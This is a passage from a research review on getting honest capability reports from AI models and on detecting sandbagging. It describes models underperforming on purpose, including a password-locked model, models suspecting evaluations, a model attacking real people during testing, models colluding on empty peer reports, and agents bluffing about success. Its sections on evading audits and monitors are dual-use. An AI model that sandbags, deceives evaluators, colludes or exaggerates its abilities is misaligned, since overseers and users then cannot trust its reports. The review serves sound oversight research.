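*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) gives another reason to be careful about ordinary training. The researchers gave four models the same 400 questions, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly, and recorded which attention heads' activity rose and fell together. Attention heads are the components that let a language model combine information from different parts of its input.

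They then sorted the heads into groups that were closely connected when the model answered honestly. Connections within these groups weakened when the model underperformed, in all four models and with all four grouping methods. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections restored more of the model's accuracy than switching off randomly chosen heads. When the model was answering honestly, switching off the same heads lowered its accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

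Niyigaba and colleagues then trained small adjustments to those heads, using a few correct answers. They compared this with ordinary training on the same answers and with putting five examples in the prompt. The table shows accuracy after each method. Where they tried two ordinary training methods, it gives the better result. The first two models were instructed to underperform, and the other two had been trained to hide their ability unless given a password.

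| Model | Five examples in the prompt | Ordinary training | Training selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, told to underperform | 16% | 68% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, told to underperform | 20% | 74% | 77% |
| Mistral base model, password | 58% | 39% | 52% |
| Mistral instruction-tuned model, password | 51% | 21% | 52% |

Ordinary training worked well on the models with instructions but poorly on those with passwords. In the auditing game, it had fully restored the performance of both sandbaggers. The models, tests and training details all differed, so it isn't clear why the results did too. Examples in the prompt did badly on the first two models and well on the other two. An evaluator who tries only one method could conclude that an ability is missing when another method would have revealed it. The safest estimate of what a model can do is the highest score from several methods.

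Methods like this require access to the model's weights, which an outside customer or regulator may not have. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns of another problem: a better account of how a model withholds ability could help an auditor recover that ability, but it could also help a bad actor train a model to resist recovery.

### Scores too low to be chance

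Evaluators who can see only a model's answers can check the wrong ones for evidence that it failed on purpose. Clinical psychologists test patients who may be faking memory loss in a similar way. The patient answers questions with two options each. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of them right by guessing, and has about a 0.3% chance of getting 15 or fewer right out of 50. A patient who does that badly has probably recognized the right answers and avoided them.

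*Below-Chance Blindness* applied this reasoning to three small open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. After being told to underperform, each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Guessing would score 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

The models failed to produce the pattern for different reasons. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B underperformed by favouring the options labelled E and F, regardless of their content. In physics, its accuracy rose by 33 points on questions where E was correct. When told to choose the least likely answer, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3%. These two models could therefore recognize and avoid right answers, but they mostly didn't when told to "deliberately underperform".

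In a follow-up experiment, Cacioli reordered the answer options to test whether Llama was avoiding particular answers or favouring particular letters. The model chose E about half the time in both arrangements. It scored 72% when the right answer was at E and 4% when the right answer was at A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly. Its choices on individual questions were less consistent than Cacioli had predicted, so the evidence that it favours certain letters comes from the overall distribution.

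An uneven spread of answer letters would expose this model, but probably not a more capable one that chose its wrong answers by their content. Below-chance scores are also rare among people who fake symptoms, so the absence of one is weak evidence of honest effort. The test can't be used where guessing almost never succeeds. For example, a model that deliberately fixes none of 50 software bugs gets the same score as one that can't fix them.

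### When the pass mark gives the sandbagger away

The order of a model's scores might reveal deliberate failure that their average doesn't. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, using a simulation with no language models. An agent takes 50 tests of dangerous ability and earns between 0 and 90 points on each. If its total reaches a limit, the evaluator removes it. Otherwise, it acts freely for a further period. The agent's strongest action averages 78 points and its weakest averages 2.

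An agent that values points and knows the rules does best by holding back. With a limit of 1,000, it used its strongest action for the first 5 to 10 tests and then mostly weaker ones. An agent with no dangerous ability would use the weakest action throughout. The proposed statistical test compares how probable the observed scores would be for each kind of agent. The strongest action earns 90 points 75% of the time and the weakest does 1% of the time, so a single 90 at the start is 75 times as likely from the agent that is holding back.

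With a limit of 500, the test distinguished the two kinds of agent almost perfectly, no matter how long the agent was free afterward. With a limit of 100, which allows only one answer worth 90 points, the test was almost useless when the agent could expect just 100 more rounds. A strict limit lets the sandbagger show so little ability that its best strategy looks the same as incapacity.

Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping agents unaware of how strict the limit is and of how much freedom they would gain by passing. Not knowing either one would weaken their reason to hold back. The test depends on strong assumptions. The evaluator must know what scores to expect from an incapable model, and the sandbagger must follow the strategy that would be best if nobody ran this test. An agent that anticipated the test could hold back from the start.

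### Models that suspect a test

A held-out check assumes that a model behaves the same way on the audited tasks as it does at work, and that assumption has become harder to make. AISI concluded from pre-release testing that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026, and the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

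凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. It also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

The 96% doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether it then did worse. It should also be compared with the rate in ordinary work. Suppose a model can solve 70% of tasks but fails on purpose whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of audited tasks but only 20% of real ones, it succeeds at 7% of audited tasks and 56% of real ones, so the audit greatly understates how well it performs at work. If it suspects a test in 96% of both, it succeeds at about 3% of each, and the audit correctly predicts its performance at work, at least until something convinces the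 model that the work is real.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, its report on the model's testing, comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Its investigators used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice. They found this in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. As cheema complains, the card gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The 43% could include cases where the model became more careful as well as cases where it held something back, so it is not a rate of sandbagging.

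A model can also be wrong about being in a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's written suspicion of being tested explains what it did, or fix an audit by discarding every run in which the model mentions a test.

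The absence of a written suspicion doesn't prove much either. Reading a model's reasoning seemed the best hope of catching one that decides for itself to sandbag, because it would have to work out when to fail, but it may be able to do that without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. Deciding to answer a question wrongly may take far less thought than that. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

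An evaluator can look for sandbagging without knowing a model's true ability. The method, used in *Propensities Please*, is to give the model the same task with and without a sign that the task is part of a dangerous-capability test. A lower score with the sign is evidence of deliberate failure. Equal scores are less informative, because the model may have suspected a test both times.

A better safeguard for ordinary work is to use real jobs as the audit. If the principal assigns some jobs at random, including to models that reported a low chance of success, the model has no artificial test to recognize. It may still fail on purpose to avoid the work, but it can't do badly in the audit and well on the job. Evaluators can't use this method to check whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, so they have to rely on artificial tests for the abilities a model has most reason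 to hide.

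## Comparing models' reports with one another when outcomes cannot be checked

Every method so far needs someone to find out, at least occasionally, whether a model succeeded, but sometimes nobody can. A company may learn only years later whether a research plan was sound, and a security review's clients may never know what it missed. *Peer prediction* scores reports without outcomes, by rewarding each report for how well it helps predict what other participants report.

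### Scoring without an answer key

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed the method for people who rate things such as products and vendors. The system uses each rater's reported opinion to forecast another rater's report, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. A diner who liked a restaurant has some reason to think others did too, so an honest review gives the best forecast. Honesty is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to misreport.

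Computing the forecast requires knowing in advance how one rater's opinion relates to another's. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids this by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Answers score best when they turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 100 models say whether they can do a task. Thirty say no, but the average prediction across all 100 was that only 15 would. "No" is twice as common as predicted, so it scores well even though most models said yes.

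*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested this on overclaiming by people. Participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, a third of which were invented. The scoring heavily penalized claims to recognize the invented items, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. But Prelec's guarantee needs a very large number of respondents per question, and a principal may have only a few models.

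*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduces a version for small groups that answer many yes-or-no questions. It scores two participants by how often they agree on the same task, minus how often their answers to different tasks would match. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and two models independently judge each task's difficulty with 80% accuracy. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of tasks. Their answers to different tasks would match half the time, so each model scores 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. If both call every task easy, their answers always match, whether on the same task or different ones, so they score zero.

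The participants can differ in ability. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, they agree on 58% of tasks and earn 0.08. Either would earn more by becoming more accurate. Dasgupta and Ghosh require only that nobody does worse than guessing. They prove that nobody earns more in any other equilibrium than in the one where everyone reports honestly with full effort.

### Honest, empty and inverted reports

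A newer kind of score measures directly how much one report helps to predict another. The *source* is the participant whose report is being scored, and the *target* is another participant. An *expert*, which can be a third model, predicts the target's answer before and after seeing the source's. The source receives

log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

Suppose two models report whether each task is feasible. When both are honest, each answers yes for half of the tasks, and their answers agree 80% of the time. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.5. The source scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 if the two answers agree and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 if they disagree. An honest source therefore averages 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193.

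| Source's strategy | Average score if the expert takes it at face value | Average score once the expert has learned the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Always says yes | −0.223 | 0 |
| Says the opposite of what it believes | −0.639 | 0.193 |

An expert that trusts the source penalizes both kinds of misreport. But an expert that has seen enough past answers learns to reverse an inverted report, which then scores as well as an honest one. The average score then equals the *mutual information* between the two models' answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Mutual information depends on how well the reports separate different cases, so consistently swapping their labels doesn't change it.

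This is a serious limitation for capability self-reports. A model that states 95% whenever it believes 60%, and 80% whenever it believes 30%, gives a well-informed expert the same information as an honest model would. The score can protect discrimination but gives the model little reason to be calibrated. A principal with past outcomes could correct such reports with a conversion table, but peer prediction is meant for principals who have few or no outcomes.

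### A small expert and larger participants

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this score to language models. Each participant acts as source once for every other participant, who is the target. The expert reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question with only the source's answer. The experimenters measure the probability the expert gives to the target's actual answer, then repeat this without the source's answers.

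The idea relies on an asymmetry between participants. Better-informed participants can help predict the answers of less informed ones, but not the other way round. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this in their slides by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is three, but the correct answer is four. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four.

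Qiu and colleagues prove that when all participants and experts share a *prior*, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. Sharing a prior means agreeing beforehand on how likely each combination of answers is. Real models don't share a prior, so a second theorem allows their priors to differ. It assumes that the differences are limited, that the pools of participants and experts are large, and that their priors are drawn independently from one population. Under these conditions, a participant has, with high probability, almost nothing to gain by misreporting. Models that a few companies train on overlapping data may not satisfy the independence condition.

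In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first taught an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, using 50,000 false but convincing answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about a sixtieth of the size, with no special training. The questions came from a set of 37,079 across 85 subjects, and the reward did not depend on the correct answers. The model's original accuracy was 50.8%.

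| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after peer-prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

This worked better than having a model grade the answers directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues also compared participants instructed to answer honestly with copies instructed to deceive. Peer prediction separated the two better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times its size. Direct grading did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the grader's size. They compare the expert to a juror and the participant to a witness. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, whereas a capable one can work out most of the answer alone,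 so a false statement damages the weak juror's predictions more and the witness is penalized more.

The other results are less consistent. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, where chance is 50%. The best pairing had an expert larger than the participants. The results for correctness are more worrying. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether answers were right, for participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

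| Size of the expert or grader | 0.135B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct grading | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues note that comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no result makes any correlation look small, and that averages for whole subjects correlate at 0.50. This doesn't explain why the correlation turned negative with that expert. The correlation also varies by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best, so a principal still needs some ground truth to set up the method.

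### Competence that only the model knows about

All these experiments scored answers to questions, where every participant was trying to find the same truth. A capability self-report is different because each model reports on itself. If one model can't read scanned documents, no other model's report about its own abilities depends on that fact. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in their slides the general problem that a participant has no incentive to report information it knows nobody else has. They suggest using a large and varied group, so that nobody can be sure of being the only one to know something, but call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

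For capability reports, the score can even reward withholding private information. Suppose the model whose honest answers agreed with the target's 80% of the time now lacks a tool that half of the feasible-looking tasks require. If it honestly answers no on those tasks too, its answers match the target's less closely, and its average score falls from 0.193 to 0.063. It would score about three times as high by ignoring the missing tool and reporting only whether the task looks feasible for a typical model. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which treats a participant's answer as all the information it has. Here, the model has two pieces of information, whether the task looks feasible and whether it has the required tool, but can give only a single yes or no.

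A principal could ask two separate questions: how hard the task is for models in general, and how likely this model is to succeed at it. Peer prediction suits the first question, but it gives the model no reason to answer the second truthfully, so the principal would still need outcomes or some other evidence to check that answer.

Task difficulty may account for much of what a principal wants to know. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor that uses only a task's properties can forecast success on unseen SWE-bench Verified problems with an AUROC of 0.841. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts an agent's success on tasks nobody has tried by combining such properties with estimates of the agent's ability. If a separate program can already estimate difficulty this well, the principal may have little need to offer models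 rewards for their opinions on it.

### Having models forecast one another

A principal could also ask each model to forecast how likely its peers are to succeed at a task. Every model would see the task and each peer's past results on similar work, but not the peer's current claim. The principal would then compare each model's self-report with its peers' average forecast. If a model claims a 90% chance of success and its peers' forecasts average 55%, the task is a good candidate for an audit or closer supervision.

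Comparing models' reports works only if other models can predict a model's success about as well as it can itself. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They trained each model to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The two models also predicted Qwen's correctness about equally well. A model with useful private knowledge of its own competence should have predicted its own correctness better than the other model did.

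The result is weaker evidence that either model forecasts well. Llama answers about 78.3% of these questions correctly, so a forecaster that always predicted success would do about as well as they do. Perhaps neither model learned enough from the question alone for private knowledge to show in its forecasts.

Forecasts improved when the predictor could see the finished answer and had learned from many models' past results. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. It predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Llama3-70B's own untrained confidence. For Qwen3-8B's answers, it scored 0.87, compared with 0.84 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. Its calibration was worse on a new dataset, with an error of 0.105, but adjusting its predictions using outcomes from 5% of that dataset cut the error to 0.031.

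Other models' results can also help estimate a model's overall ability. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) measures the probability a model assigns to the actions in 500 recorded runs, then predicts its success rate from the success rates of models that respond similarly. In one text-based household game, predictions from 99 other models correlated with actual success rates at 0.88, with a typical error of 9 percentage points. Model size alone gave a correlation of 0.63. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and gives one success rate per environment instead of a forecast for each task.

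Some evidence suggests that models do have private knowledge of themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its answers to altered questions, and it helped more than explanations from different models that had given the same answer. The finding doesn't directly contradict Xiao and colleagues, because it concerns how a model behaves rather than whether it succeeds, but it is a reason not to discard self-reports altogether.

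The forecasters in these studies had nothing to gain from their forecasts. In a market, a model might underrate a rival to win the rival's work, so the principal should use forecasters that can't be given the task. The principal can audit some tasks and score the forecasts for them with a proper scoring rule. For the remaining tasks, it has to rely on the same models' forecasts without checking them.

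### When the peers have seen the work

A model that examines another model's finished work can provide more than a guess about the task's difficulty. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read an answer and measures the probability it assigns to each word. Low probabilities are a sign that the answer may be wrong. The measurement doesn't require a known correct answer or any new text from the second model.

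A principal can also build a stand-in for the outcome from peers' opinions and score the self-report against it. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes ways to build the stand-in from other participants' forecasts. The stand-in will sometimes be wrong, but a *surrogate scoring rule*, defined in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), corrects for the errors if the principal can estimate how often they occur.

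Suppose a panel of reviewer models wrongly rejects 20% of successful work and wrongly approves 20% of failures. Let *z* be its verdict, 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and let *L*(*z*) be the Brier loss the report would receive if the verdict were the true outcome. The corrected loss is

[0.8 · *L*(*z*) − 0.2 · *L*(1 − *z*)] / 0.6

A model that reported 70% has a corrected loss of −0.043 if the panel approves its work and 0.623 if the panel rejects it. The panel approves successful work 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss for a success is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, which equals the Brier loss for reporting 70% and succeeding. The corrected loss also averages to the Brier loss for failures, so the model does best by reporting its actual belief. Unlike the mutual-information score, the corrected loss penalizes consistent exaggeration.

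The correction assumes that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the model's reasons for its report. Suppose that on some tasks a model's code always contains a flaw that no reviewer notices. The model fails all of these tasks, but the panel approves its code every time, so the model scores best by reporting 100%, even if it knows about the flaw.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% on another. More accurate models were more alike in their errors, so replacing every model with a better one may not help.

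*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three leading models' errors in forecasting real events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone produces the same error in every good forecaster. But with correlation this high, a second model's agreement adds much less evidence than a second person's would.

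Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much it adds. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared them with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *c*, the panel is worth about

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*c*]

independent votes. Here *c* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always.

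Choosing models from different companies is the obvious remedy, but it seems to achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept a false claim with probability

*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]

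If two models each err on 20% of claims, they both err on 4% of claims when their errors are independent, 8.2% when the correlation *ρ* is 0.26, and 9.8% when *ρ* is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues read the judgments of 15 models from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another way of reading the activity, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A principal may gain more from choosing accurate reviewers than varied ones.

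Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and finds that, on open-ended mathematics and coding, all the models tested fail on the same problem 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations suggest. If the models agreed on a wrong answer to such a problem, their agreement would make it look well supported.

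Asking each question in two opposite forms exposes some of these errors even when outcomes can't be checked. If two models both accept "this program will pass" and "this program will fail", each has made a mistake whatever the program does. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written judgments. The method can't detect the rest, because both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

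### Collusion and empty agreement

Even if every model knows the truth, a group can earn higher rewards by agreeing to report something else. In the earlier peer-prediction schemes, always saying "good" or always saying "bad" is an equilibrium, and Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that at least one of these earns a higher reward than honesty. Their scheme subtracts from the reward how often reports on different tasks agree, so constant answers earn nothing.

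That correction can fail when tasks differ, as they usually do in a market for AI work. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three yes-or-no tasks, one of which gets far more yes answers than the others. Under a generalization of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, two honest participants average about −0.08, while one who always says no averages about 0.15 against an honest partner. The scheme treats the difference between tasks as a lack of agreement. Mandal and colleagues fix this by comparing the answers to each task with what the particular mix of other tasks would produce. Their method requires knowing or estimating the usual pattern of answers for each task, which takes many reports on similar work.

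Participants can also coordinate on something irrelevant. Suppose two models agree to answer yes when the task description has an even number of words and no otherwise. Their answers always match, and if half the descriptions have an even number of words, an expert who has learned the pattern gives each model a score of ln(1/0.5) = 0.693, over three times the honest score. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme would give them 0.50 instead of 0.18. The proofs that honesty earns the highest score don't cover this case, because they assume that a participant's report depends only on its own judgment of the task.

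Qiu and colleagues tested a simpler problem by varying how many of four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored better than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, each participant still gained on average by switching to honesty, even when the other three were deceptive. The deceptive participants were instructed separately and had no shared plan, so the test provides little evidence about models that coordinate. One company that enters several copies of its model could easily fill half a small group.

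A few trustworthy reports may be enough to stop models from agreeing on uninformative answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if each task has any chance, however small, of including an honest participant who is right more than half the time, full effort and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium. The mechanism works without identifying that participant. A principal could add reports from its own reviewer or the results of occasional audits. The proof doesn't show how quickly the group would reach this equilibrium, and colluders have very little incentive to change if the chance is very small.

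Researchers have begun to use peer prediction in AI systems that weigh competing sources. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang et al., 2026) breaks a draft summary into separate claims, records each source's position on every claim, and drops the sources that rate as unreliable on a multi-task score. This improved factual accuracy. The method is much better suited to sources that discuss the same facts than to models that each describe a different private ability.

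### When a yes wins the job

Neither a peer score nor an accuracy score cancels the allocation benefit. In the earlier example, the honest model says no to half the tasks and averages 0.193. If it says yes to everything and the expert learns to ignore it, its score falls to zero, but it is given twice as many tasks. With a benefit of *b* per task, the extra tasks are worth *b*/2 on average, so it gains overall by lying whenever *b* is above about 0.39. The model that relabels 60% as 95% and 30% as 80% loses no peer score, so if the principal accepts any claim above 65%, even a tiny benefit makes the exaggeration worthwhile.

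The principal can deduct the benefit, as Boutilier proposed, or assign the work using forecasts from models that can't win the job instead of the candidate's own report. If Xiao and colleagues are right that outsiders predict about as well as the model itself, the principal would lose little information by relying on those forecasts. But seeing the finished answer and knowing how models had done before helped outsiders most, and a principal choosing who should do a task has only the past results.

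## Relying on reputation over repeated tasks

A principal that uses the same model repeatedly builds up a record of its results, and sometimes that record is the principal's only leverage over the model. For example, a subscriber to a coding assistant can't fine it for a false claim or pay it according to its Brier loss, but she can stop using it. Arghal and colleagues designed their game, in which they measured a language model's exaggeration, to study this case, and they also solved the game mathematically.

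The user pays the agent 0.10 for each task she delegates, and delegating is worthwhile for her only if the task has more than a 60% chance of success. Only the agent knows whether that chance is 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one), and it makes either a high report (85%) or a low report (15%). Easy tasks make up 80% of an able agent's work and 20% of a less able agent's. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees over two rounds. The user revises her opinion of the agent's honesty and ability after each report and outcome, but she sees an outcome only if she delegates.

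### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the user believes every report and thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is able. The agent gets a hard task. If it truthfully reports a 15% chance of success, it earns no fee, and her estimate that it is able falls to 20%, since hard tasks mostly go to less able agents. If it bluffs and reports 85%, it earns the fee and her estimate rises to 80%. The agent will probably fail, but she expects 15% of honest high reports to end in failure whether or not the agent is able, so she attributes the failure to bad luck and her estimate stays at 80%.

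Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. In the second round the agent has no later reputation to protect, so it always bluffs. The proof for the first round assumes that the two sides avoid second-round outcomes that are worse for both.

The user must therefore expect some bluffing, and how much an agent can get away with depends on its reputation. The table uses the game's parameters to show how often she would expect a high report to be followed by success if strategic agents always reported high.

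| Belief that the agent is honest | Belief that it is able | First round | Second round, after a success | Second round, after a failure | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 58.8% | – | – | Distrusted |
| 70% | 50% | 68.8% | 73.9% | 49.6% | Fragile |
| 90% | 50% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 62.2% | Robust |
| 85% | 2.5% | 60.2% | 56.6% | 32.9% | Exposed |

The distrusted agent gets no work whatever it reports. The user is least protected against the robust agent, the one she trusts most, because it stays above the 60% line even after a failure and so bluffs on every hard task.

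With the fragile reputation in the table, an agent that bluffs on a hard task earns one fee now and has an 85% chance of losing the next. It bluffs every time only if it gives the first round more than 46% of the total weight. A more patient agent bluffs on a third of its hard tasks. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then attribute failures to bad luck again and bluffing would carry no penalty. At that rate, a failure leaves her expecting exactly 60%, so she is indifferent and sometimes forgives it. Extra patience doesn't reduce the agent's bluffing further, but it leads the user to forgive more failures, 61% if the first round carries a quarter of the weight and 94% if it carries a twentieth. If her belief in the agent's honesty were 80% instead of 70%, it would bluff on 55% of hard tasks, and from 88% it would bluff on all of them.

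An exposed agent loses the next job even if it succeeds, because a high report from an agent so unlikely to be able to do the task is itself suspicious. Even after a success, the user's belief in the agent's honesty falls from 85% to 78%. Such an agent bluffs every time if it values the present fee more than the next one. This case is rare and did not occur in any of the 25 combinations of beliefs in the experiment.

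### Why an agent would call an easy task hard

The agent earns money only when the user delegates, so under-reporting makes sense only if she treats a low report at least as well as a high one. Honest agents make that difficult, because they report every easy task as easy. Let *h* be the user's belief that the agent is honest, and suppose strategic agents report high on a share *σ*⁻ of hard tasks and *σ*⁺ of easy ones. A low report is at least as good a sign of an easy task only if

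*σ*⁻ − *σ*⁺ ≥ *h*/(1 − *h*)

The left side can't exceed 1, so *h* can't exceed one half. In equilibrium *h* must be strictly less than one half, so the user has to think that honest agents are a minority.

In one such equilibrium, the user believes the agent has a 30% chance of being honest and a 70% chance of being able, and the first round carries a quarter of the weight. Strategic agents report every easy task as hard and 58% of hard tasks as easy. Tasks reported as hard then have a 61% chance of success, compared with 53% for those reported as easy, so the user delegates only the tasks reported as hard. An agent with a hard task can report it as easy so that the user refuses to delegate it, which hides the agent's likely failure.

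Real users and models seem unlikely to settle into this. But the result depends on the agent gaining whenever the user chooses it. A model that avoids safeguards by seeming weak has a reason to under-report its capabilities no matter how many other models are honest.

### What the bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues combined the language model's measured reports with the game's payoffs to calculate how much a user would lose. They measured the loss against what she would gain by using a perfectly honest agent instead of doing every task herself. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of that gain. Of this loss, 71% came from information that the reports no longer carried, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed couldn't recover that part.

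Suppose that in a single round half of all agents are honest, half are able, and strategic ones bluff on 56% of hard tasks, the average rate in the experiment. If every agent were honest, the user would gain 0.25 on each easy task, or 0.125 per task overall. The bluffs lead her to delegate 14% of tasks that she should have done herself, losing 0.45 on each, which removes half her gain. Knowing about the bluffs doesn't help her, because tasks with a high report still succeed 70% of the time and delegating them is still her best choice.

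Scepticism helps more when agents are worse. If only 10% of agents are honest and 30% are able, a trusting user loses 148% of the gain, which leaves her worse off than with no agent, while a sceptical user refuses them all and loses 100%. In the full calculation, lost information made up 59% of the damage when the user put the chance that an agent was honest at 10%, and 95% when she put it at 90%.

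The trusting user's loss shrinks as the share of able agents rises, but it doesn't disappear. If every agent is strategic, her loss falls from 562% of the gain when no agents are able to 36% when all are. She breaks even when 64% are able. Above 73%, she does better than a user who knows how agents bluff but misjudges how many are able, because that user turns away agents worth hiring.

The 68% loss comes from one model and one prompt. That prompt produced the least bluffing of those tested, and the loss reached 85% under another. Arghal and colleagues measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents always report high ability in the second, which accounts for about two thirds of the loss. For less able agents, they used the reports of a model told it was able. In a smaller test, a model told it was less able bluffed 11 percentage points less often, so the calculation probably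 overstates the loss. The average also treats every combination of beliefs as equally common, which no real market would match. The figure shows that bluffing can destroy most of the value of delegating, but it doesn't estimate what actual users lose.

### Longer histories

With two rounds, the user has at most one result to learn from, but a real principal may see hundreds. An able agent that bluffs on every hard task succeeds on 71% of the tasks it rates at 85%, and a hundred results would usually be enough to detect the bluffing. If it bluffs on only a third of the hard tasks, it succeeds on 80%, and detecting this reliably takes about 500 results. Principals can collect enough results sooner by pooling their records. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of a customer with ten past jobs who learns from another customer's fifty.

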